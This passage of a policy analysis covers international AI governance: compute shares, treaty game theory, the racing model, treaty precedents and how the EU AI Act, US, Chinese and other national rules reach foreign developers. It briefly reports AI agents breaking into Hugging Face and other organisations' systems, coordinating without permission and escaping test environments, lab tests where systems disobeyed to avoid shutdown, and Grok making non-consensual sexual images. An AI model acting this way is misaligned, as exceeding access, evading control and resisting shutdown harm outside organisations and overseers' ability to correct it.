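| Computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 25% | 85% | 10% |
| Destination of AI chips since 2022, by computing power | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | 28% | 90% | 18% |
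| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 55% | 33% | 12% | 45% | 67% | 12% |

The chip figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises an analysis of customs records. The model figures are shares of the 107 notable models in the Panel's count. China produced a third of those models with perhaps a tenth of the chips, so its share of chips understates how much an agreement without China would miss.

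The cluster shares are less reliable than they look. They match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) describes coverage of Chinese companies as particularly poor and says the compilers found less than 4% of Google's own AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the compilers still thought the overall distribution was broadly representative, but Epoch AI has since retired the dataset.

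A cluster's location also doesn't show who uses it, because cloud customers can rent computing power from abroad. China's share is even smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5%. These figures leave out smuggled chips and the foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, and including them would raise its share to nearly 8%.

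The same calculation can be made for developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. A slowdown without Meta, which rejected the idea in September 2026, would cover about 84% of the five developers' computing power, or about 74% if SpaceXAI also stayed out. These estimates have wide margins of error (Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million) and include no Chinese developers.

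According to the Panel, a single company has at least 80% of the world market at each of several steps in chip production. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs the ones for AI. Countries with few AI clusters can therefore strongly influence who gets to build more. China has no equivalent to these companies yet. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

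None of these measures counts the people who use AI. A rule about AI in hospitals applies to every hospital in the member countries, no matter where the developer trained the model, so a country's share of the world's computing power hardly matters for rules of that kind.

High coverage is also easy to get if an agreement requires little. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so it covers at least 90% of the known computing power, but the declaration doesn't limit how anyone uses that power.

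### Free riding

Outsiders can also change how members behave. The standard treatment in economics, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), starts from the fact that no court can make a state join a treaty. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member does better by leaving or cheating, and that members would actually carry out any threat that keeps the others in.

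One of his numerical examples fits AI reasonably well. Suppose five identical countries each decide whether to restrain some risky activity. Restraint costs a country 4 and brings a benefit of 3 to every country, itself included. If z countries restrain themselves, then:

payoff with restraint = 3z − 4

payoff without restraint = 3z

A country that acts alone loses 1, but if all five act, each gains 11. Barrett assumes that treaty members choose whatever is best for them as a group and then keep their word.

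| Members of the treaty | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (it does not bother with restraint) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | no outsiders |

When all five countries are members, one that leaves gets 12 instead of 11. With four members, the next to leave gets 9 instead of 8, and with three, the next gets 6 instead of 5. The departures stop at two members, because if either left, the other would also give up restraint and both would get nothing. Two countries therefore cooperate and three free ride, and the five gain 22 in total instead of the 55 they would gain if all cooperated.

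In this version of the model, the number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the ratio of the cost of restraint to the benefit it brings each country. Here the ratio is 4/3, so there are two members. If restraint cost 149 and the benefit were 1, as many as 150 countries could sustain an agreement, but each would gain only 1. Barrett concludes that very wide agreements sustain themselves only when there is little to gain from them. He had already found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

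Real treaties often have more members than this. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* gives an average of 25 countries for environmental agreements. One explanation, which Barrett takes from the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, is that governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them and are therefore easy to comply with. The AI declarations with the most supporters seem to fit this explanation.

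Barrett's model assumes that countries are identical, and of its assumptions this one fits AI worst. Two countries with 90% of the known computing power could produce most of the benefit of restraint alone, and in the model two countries can always sustain full cooperation. By this reasoning, an agreement between the United States and China is more promising than a worldwide treaty without either. But Barrett also assumes that countries can see what the others do, and neither government can yet verify what the other's developers are doing.

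### Regulatory arbitrage

Unlike free riding, regulatory arbitrage involves moving an activity to a place with weaker rules, which is profitable whenever the savings exceed the cost of the move.

Suppose a testing rule costs a developer $100 million a year. If the developer can avoid the rule by training its models in a non-member country for an extra $30 million, it saves $70 million. Cloud services make this easier, because engineers in one country can train a model on chips in another. But if members apply the rule to every model sold in their territory, training elsewhere saves nothing unless the developer is willing to lose those customers.

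Regulatory arbitrage may be a smaller problem for frontier models than for other products. Most leading developers are American, and their government hasn't accepted any international limits they would need to escape. A developer that left the United States could also find it harder to get chips. Countries that adopt strict rules and host smaller developers face a greater risk, because they could lose investment without making the most capable models any safer.

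### The racing model

A developer may also cut precautions because it fears that a less careful rival will get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a deliberately simple model to work out how bad this could get.

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

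If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses the same level of safety. With n teams, the probability of disaster is:

risk = 1 − μ/(e × n)

The risk is zero whenever μ is at least e × n. The table shows the results for μ = 1 from this formula and from a second one that Armstrong and colleagues derive for teams that know each other's capabilities.

| Conditions | Two teams | Five teams |
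|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, capabilities public | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities public | 42% | 67% |

These percentages depend on the inputs chosen and are not forecasts. They show that more teams and more hostility both increase the danger. More surprisingly, publishing everyone's capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Governments that want more testing of AI models should take this possibility seriously, although the model does not cover whether checking rivals' precautions, rather than their capabilities, would help.

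Partial agreements can still help in the model if they reduce the number of teams. If four of five hostile teams merged and the fifth stayed outside, the risk would fall from 80% to 50%, assuming no team knew the others' capabilities. A promise by four teams to be careful is much less reliable. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk, and the four teams' precautions would lower their scores, giving the careless fifth team a better chance of winning.

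The model's weakest assumption is that the first success ends the contest. Developers of frontier models have repeatedly overtaken one another, so falling a few months behind has not put them out of the contest. The model also assumes that every disaster is total, but a developer might have a smaller accident first and become more careful.

### When outsiders undo an agreement

An outsider can therefore ruin one agreement and hardly affect another.

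| Problem | Outsiders can undo the agreement if | Outsiders do little damage if |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Everyone enjoys the benefits but only members pay | Members can keep some benefits, such as trade or chips, for each other |
| Regulatory arbitrage | Developers can move cheaply and keep their customers | The rule applies wherever companies sell the product |
| Racing | Skipping precautions gives a large advantage and coming first is decisive | Members have a long lead, or carelessness gains little |
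| A single catastrophic failure | One uncontrolled system could harm every country | Most of the harm stays in the country that allowed it |

Treaty designers can change some of these conditions. Members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with non-members, which made staying outside expensive. *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy, describes a related proposal by the economist William Nordhaus that countries that cut emissions give each other trade benefits and withhold them from everyone else.

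Access to chips could serve the same purpose for AI, and a club could use it to bring in a middle-sized country. But the club could hardly use it against the United States, which controls much of that access.

### Treaties that lacked major powers

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is a severe case of free riding. According to Harstad, thirty-five countries committed to cut emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels in its first period. The United States signed but never ratified. China ratified, but as a developing country it had no target. The countries that stayed bound by their targets largely met them, helped by purchased credits and the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe, but world emissions kept rising. Kyoto failed more because of which countries had obligations than because of noncompliance. Barrett notes that it lacked trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol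 to deter free riders.

The Mine Ban Treaty, also from 1997, did much better without the United States, Russia, China or India. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, but have since risen. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992 and has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War, so the norm against them probably had some influence even on a non-member.

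A country that clears its minefields protects its own farmers and children whatever China does, and this helped the mine ban treaty survive. The protection is weaker for a country that fears invasion by a non-member. After Russia laid mines across Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and early 2026. By then, the United States had sent mines to Ukraine, which was still a member.

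The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had a different set of outsiders. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were founding members in 1968, but China and France stayed out until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four now have nuclear weapons, so the treaty didn't stop determined outsiders. But there are nine nuclear-armed states today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared by the 1970s. Inspections, export controls and American and Soviet protection of allies all helped limit the number, and their effects are hard to separate from the treaty's.

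Of the three treaties, the nuclear treaty is the most encouraging precedent for AI but the least comparable. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it because it mainly restricted other countries, whereas an agreement on frontier AI models would restrict the United States and China most. Rules on how hospitals, employers or police forces use AI are closer to the Mine Ban Treaty, because each member's own citizens get most of the protection. A limit on training frontier models is closer to Kyoto, because members would accept the restrictions while every country shared the benefit.

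### What 224 studies found about treaties

Three cases can't show what treaties usually do. Steven Hoffman, a Canadian specialist in international law and health, spent ten years leading a review of the quantitative research on treaties' effects, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. By his account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

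Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. The team found no measurable benefit on average from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Poirier and Hoffman add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

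This is bad news for the Council of Europe convention, which relies on reports and national oversight and has no sanctions. It is also a reason not to expect too much from getting every country to join. Every UN member except the United States has joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, yet that treaty had the most harmful results in the review, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

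Studies that measured change from the date of signing found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification, and studies of entry into force found none. Negotiating and signing may therefore change governments' behaviour more than the legal duties do. If so, the twenty states that have signed the AI convention without ratifying it may already have completed the most useful part of the process.

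The review has important limits. Governments choose which treaties to join and usually regulate the easier problems first, so treaties with sanctions may differ from the rest in other ways. The team converted every result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from statistical noise. A small effect in a large study can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small one. Failing to detect a benefit is weaker evidence than showing there was none. The review also did not test whether treaties do worse when a major power is missing, so the individual cases remain the better evidence on that question.

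### The Grok images

Late in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Users uploaded photographs and told it to undress the people in them. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Grok made thousands of such images an hour, some of children.

Governments responded separately. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that carries Grok, and India demanded reports on compliance. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. The company then stopped Grok from making sexualised deepfakes in places where they are illegal, but users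 elsewhere could still make them.

Just Security blames the lack of international coordination, arguing that governments were willing to act but had no channels for acting together. It proposes a network through which national AI institutes would share data within 24 to 48 hours of a cross-border harm.

The harm is well documented, but this explanation is only partly convincing. Major jurisdictions knew about the images and reacted within days, so faster warnings would have changed little. The main obstacle was that countries prohibited different things and could enforce only their own laws. Unlike a notification network, a common rule would have dealt with that. National law did have some effect, since xAI changed its product where the law required it to.

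xAI had joined some international initiatives, making the Seoul commitments in 2024 and signing the safety chapter of the EU's code in 2025. These commitments did not prevent the images, probably because the Seoul text is aimed at severe risks from frontier models and lets each developer decide which risks are intolerable.

### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and accessed Australia's health statistics, and these incidents are even harder to blame on companies outside global initiatives. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the agents in the Hugging Face case had also coordinated with one another without permission.

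The failure occurred among the companies and countries that had promised the most. OpenAI had joined all the main international commitments for developers, and the United States belonged to the network of testing institutes.

Full membership of the Council of Europe convention might not have helped either. Lawyers could argue about whether its exemption for research and development covered an experiment that was supposed to stay inside a test environment. None of the international AI agreements obliged OpenAI or the American government to warn another country that an agent had reached its systems.

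Unauthorised access has been documented, but that doesn't by itself show that anyone was hurt. The Panel has better evidence of harm from AI-generated sexual abuse material, cyberattacks in which criminals used AI, and chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs and were linked to several deaths.

Its warnings about catastrophe are predictions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have disobeyed instructions in order to avoid being shut down. These tests make a loss of control more plausible, but they are not examples of one outside the laboratory. The warnings about novices using AI to make biological weapons and authoritarian governments using concentrated AI to hold on to power are also predictions, as is the claim that absent powers will set off a careless race. The racing model explains why such a race could happen, and developers have complained of competitive pressure, but nobody has shown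 that a country's refusal to join an agreement caused a particular accident.

### The case for overlapping forums

Kerry, who prefers small groups partly for their speed, also argues that many overlapping forums are more robust than one agreement that includes everyone. He takes this idea from Elinor Ostrom, the Nobel-winning economist who called such arrangements polycentric governance. If one forum stalls, governments can continue in another, and an idea that works in one can spread to the rest. Kerry also thinks AI is poorly suited to central control at this stage, because most of the relevant data is known only to a small group of experts, whereas climate scientists can work from a huge public record of observations.

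Hoffman's review partly supports the argument about small groups. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not, and effects tended to be weaker when the negotiating group was larger. But small groups may choose easier problems, and much of the economic organisations' success comes from trade treaties.

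The argument that overlapping forums are robust depends on the forums failing for different reasons. If five forums each have an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If one country can block all five and has a 50% chance of doing so, the chance that all five fail is at least 50%, and adding more forums that it can block does not lower that minimum. Overlapping forums therefore protect well against a weak host or a badly run meeting, but poorly against a determined great power.

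Governments can use several international forums to reach a reluctant government. The network of testing institutes and the G7 code include the United States, while the UN's AI bodies are a better route to China. None of these forums both covers the two countries and sets detailed rules for developers, so a measure agreed in one still has to be adopted by the others.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports a "Dialogue of Dialogues", a proposal from the first Global Dialogue for the UN to link existing initiatives instead of acting as a regulator. Costa Rica suggested a minimum version by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. This technical work could proceed without the United States or China, and would make it cheaper for companies to follow several countries' rules. According to the article, the proposal could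 not bind either power, and careless handling could fragment the rules further.

Chatham House also recommends that countries pool their computing power to depend less on the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, more than the total from all the chips that have gone to countries other than those two since 2022. Countries that pool their power could build models in neglected languages or run independent tests, but they would not match the two leaders.

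### The American case against a global body

The American government goes further than Kerry and argues that international control would be dangerous. Part of the concern is that a global body with real powers would give China a say over an industry that the United States leads, and that China could support limits it did not intend to observe. Violations would be difficult to detect. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 was equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips. If analysts are this unsure how many chips China has, inspectors would struggle to enforce a limit on how China uses them.

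The other concern is that regulation would delay useful products, and that such delays harm people. The Panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, saving thousands of patients from preventable blindness. If a global approval process had delayed this tool by two years, some of them would have lost their sight. But the tool is a specialised system for one medical task, so a limit on training frontier models need not have affected it.

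Both objections are much stronger against a body that could license models or cap computing power than against one that collects incident reports or compares tests. An incident report gives a rival no control over American developers and does not keep any product off the market. Staying away also has a disadvantage by the administration's own standards, because the UN's AI bodies exist whether or not it approves of them, and China will find it easier to shape their agenda if the United States does not try to.

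## Which rules reach the outsiders anyway?

Many laws apply to foreign firms that do business in a territory, whether or not their home governments have joined a global initiative. The United States can reject a global AI body, but it cannot exempt American companies from these laws. For frontier models, the most important one is the EU AI Act. Several American states and China also regulate their own developers.

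### What the EU AI Act demands of foreign developers

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Every sizeable chatbot developer trains models well above that threshold.

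All providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative there. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risk of large-scale harms such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must also secure the models and report serious incidents.

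A company that refused the EU's code of practice, as Meta did, still has these duties. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office expects such a company to have complied with all three chapters of the code another way. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has seen the requests from the providers' side.

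A company that refuses to sign the code keeps some discretion over how it complies with the Act. The Act requires it to assess systemic risks but gives little detail on how, and the code's detailed procedures bind only signatories. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, add that signing offers only limited protection. A provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only an official harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. Meta can therefore argue with the Commission about what counts as an adequate assessment, and OpenAI can too, to a lesser extent.

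The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could owe €600 million. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate a model itself and restrict its access to the market. Losing European customers could easily cost a large developer more than the fine.

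### Delays and amendments

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. High-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws has until August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, took effect on time. The amendment also covers the harm Grok caused a year earlier. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce sexually explicit images of people without their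 consent or child sexual abuse material, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. By October the Commission was looking into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and into Anthropic because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

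In a further request in November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months into the new regime, the Commission had sent the two companies several rounds of questions and imposed no penalty on them. That is not slow for a competition or privacy case, but AI agents had been breaking into other people's systems since July.

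The two cases may also fall outside the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question whether the law covers a model that escapes during testing, and lawyers Constantin cites say it does not. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. But it also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Commission therefore has a reasonable argument that the Act covers a model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, but a much weaker one for a model that existed only in a laboratory.

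Staffing is also a problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (Gao). Draft procedural rules would give the team more time, because each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on imposing fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

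In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the most demanding duties still rely on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results (Uuk). Until it can, a fine for a poor risk assessment will depend heavily on the company's own account of its model.

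### Do European rules change models sold elsewhere?

When the EU passed its data protection law, the GDPR, many companies rebuilt their systems to comply and then used them worldwide. Writers disagree about whether the AI Act will have a similar effect. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's argument that it mostly won't. A developer can sell an identical model everywhere, supply full documentation in Europe and disclose very little elsewhere, because paperwork is cheap compared with training.

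Iradukunda argues the opposite about the code's safety measures, because they apply to the model itself and a less safe version for other markets would be expensive to build. Both arguments can be right about different duties. A customer in Brazil gains nothing from a copyright summary written for Brussels unless the developer publishes it worldwide. The same customer does benefit if the developer trains a model to refuse requests about nerve agents and sells that version everywhere.

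The EU's influence is also limited because companies can leave its market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty. No frontier developer has left the European market altogether, and none is likely to, because it would lose revenue.

### American state laws and the federal government

No American federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model for safety. California, where most leading American developers are based, comes closest to requiring it. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The law also protects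 whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 turns part of the Seoul commitments into law. The state can now sue a company for ignoring a safety framework that the company published voluntarily. But the state does not approve the framework or limit how much risk a model may pose, and a $1 million penalty is trivial for a company of this size.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts only under certain conditions. An agent that escaped its test environment and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might not qualify.

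New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law but gives developers about 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

President Trump wants a single federal approach to replace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's law remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

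Federal testing is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to design a framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, with an emphasis on cybersecurity. The order rules out mandatory licensing. The same month, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would regulate models above a compute threshold. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion piece republished by the Geneva security institute GCSP, mentions both the order and the draft.

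In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres (Uuk). Their win may improve the chances of a federal safety law and makes a simple ban on state AI laws less likely, though Trump can veto either.

The United States has also tried to control who receives frontier models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the parameters of the most capable closed models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule would have kept models away from China but would not have made them safer for the countries allowed to buy them.

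### Chinese rules

DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers outside the international commitments face stricter pre-launch checks at home than OpenAI does. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. That covers practically every chatbot. Regulators can also order technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

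Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible or audible, and others go into the file's metadata so software can find them. The EU's transparency rules, which began to apply in August 2026, have much the same aim.

Chinese safety tests focus on different dangers from the ones that most worry Western researchers. A technical standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that threatens state power or national unity, and sets a minimum refusal rate of 95% on test questions that a model should refuse. A model could meet this standard easily and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

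China addresses catastrophic risks through guidance rather than binding rules. According to GCSP, the national standards committee TC260 has published a safety framework that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, with a separate tier for advanced systems near 10^26 operations. The binding rules of 2023 exempt models that a company has not offered to the public in China, so they do little to protect people elsewhere who download a Chinese open-weight model. They also don't cover systems that a developer uses only in its own research.

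### Twenty countries that host no frontier developer

Most governments have to regulate models that companies in the United States and China build. Schwab and colleagues examined how 20 such jurisdictions do it, counting the EU as one and including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Between June and July 2026 they searched official gazettes, legal databases and regulators' websites, and coded every relevant provision under four headings:

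- assessing systemic risks
- evaluating models and checking claims about them
- prohibiting uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

The researchers accepted only primary texts, recorded the absence of a rule as a finding, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. An AI model helped extract about 80% of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original.

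The search produced 382 provisions in 101 laws, codes, strategies and bills. Only 85 of them, or 22%, were binding. The EU had 26 of those and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had none. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions covered at least three of the four headings, so governments mostly agree on what to address, but they rarely require anything of the companies that build the models.

Evaluation is the clearest example. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory power to demand a change. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six were binding, and two of those applied to the company that built the model. Most provisions called for the company or agency to test its own system, and few specified what would count as passing.

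The two provisions that bind developers are in the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, but they describe the Korean provision in detail in the body of the paper, which is more convincing. The Korean duty is weak in practice because the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

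Incident reporting is even less regulated. Ten jurisdictions had no reporting rules of their own. Of the 27 provisions that existed, only three set both a deadline and a penalty, and two of those were European. Each duty covered only a company's own model, a bank's own systems or an agency's own work. No jurisdiction had assigned a body to combine reports from different developers, so the same fault could appear in several models without anyone connecting the cases.

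Schwab and colleagues studied legal texts rather than what companies and officials do, and the two can differ greatly. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's non-binding note on AI risks losing its licence. The number of binding provisions therefore understates the pressure on banks and suppliers that a government already supervises, but probably not the pressure on OpenAI or DeepSeek, which need no licence from any of these governments.

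The comparison also favours the EU, because the researchers took many of their categories from European law. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the whole world.

### A model that is risky in Brussels but not in Seoul

Even the two jurisdictions with binding duties on developers, the EU and South Korea, use different criteria to decide which models to watch. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the provider can try to rebut this. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test.

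A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Is the example model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | Yes |
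| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| South Korea, high-performance AI | 10^26, plus two other tests | No |
| California, frontier model | 10^26 | No |

The developer would have to test this model for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents under EU rules, but would have no obligations under the Korean or Californian provisions. The difference is only a modest burden for the company, which can follow the stricter rule everywhere. It is a bigger problem for regulators, because officials in Brussels and Seoul would collect information about different sets of models and could not easily compare it.

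The largest models of late 2026 probably exceed both thresholds, so the mismatch mainly affects models trained with less compute, including some from important outsiders. DeepSeek's V3, the December 2024 model that made the company prominent, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds, but this isn't automatic, and a compute threshold will always be more likely to miss models from more efficient developers.

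### Are national rules converging on extreme risks?

The GCSP article argues that the major powers are starting to agree about four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that people cannot control. It also finds growing agreement on compute thresholds, testing before release and prompt reporting of incidents. The article draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group. The group proposes a global compact on these same risks, so it has an interest in finding that governments already agree.

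Governments increasingly name the same dangers, which could give negotiators a starting point. The EU's rules, California's law and China's framework all refer to weapons and loss of control, while ten years ago no government had a list of such dangers.

The evidence for agreement on rules is much weaker, and some of it is wrong. The article says that Brazil and South Korea have passed laws. Brazil's general AI bill was still in committee in July 2026 after more than three years, and the country's existing binding rules on AI cover criminal law, courts and elections. South Korea has passed a law, but Schwab and colleagues found that it names no catastrophic risks. Other examples in the article are not government rules. The framework it cites for the United Arab Emirates is from G42, a company, and another example is from the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute.

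The proposed common threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations is higher than the 10^25 threshold in the EU, which has the strongest law. Testing before release is voluntary in the United States and mandatory in the EU.

Schwab and colleagues looked for prohibitions that could serve as the basis of an international agreement. They found 127, of which 90 concerned how people use AI and only 24 concerned what a system can do. One dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None dealt with offensive cyber capability, although governments may have relevant rules in defence law, which the study excluded. Countries have mostly banned manipulation, harm to children and violations of rights, which older laws already covered in some form. This evidence suggests that governments describe extreme risks in similar terms but so far have very few rules in common to address them.

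### What national and regional law cannot supply

**Shared incident data.** The EU, California and soon New York each collect reports under their own definitions, and none has to share them with the others. A fault that seems minor in each of three places may prove serious when someone combines the reports. Governments could fix part of this without a treaty. The OECD has a common incident format with 29 criteria, and Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries share their records with the EU's AI Office, which can use its powers to question the developer. The planned channel between Washington and Beijing would cover only incidents that the two governments choose to disclose to each other.

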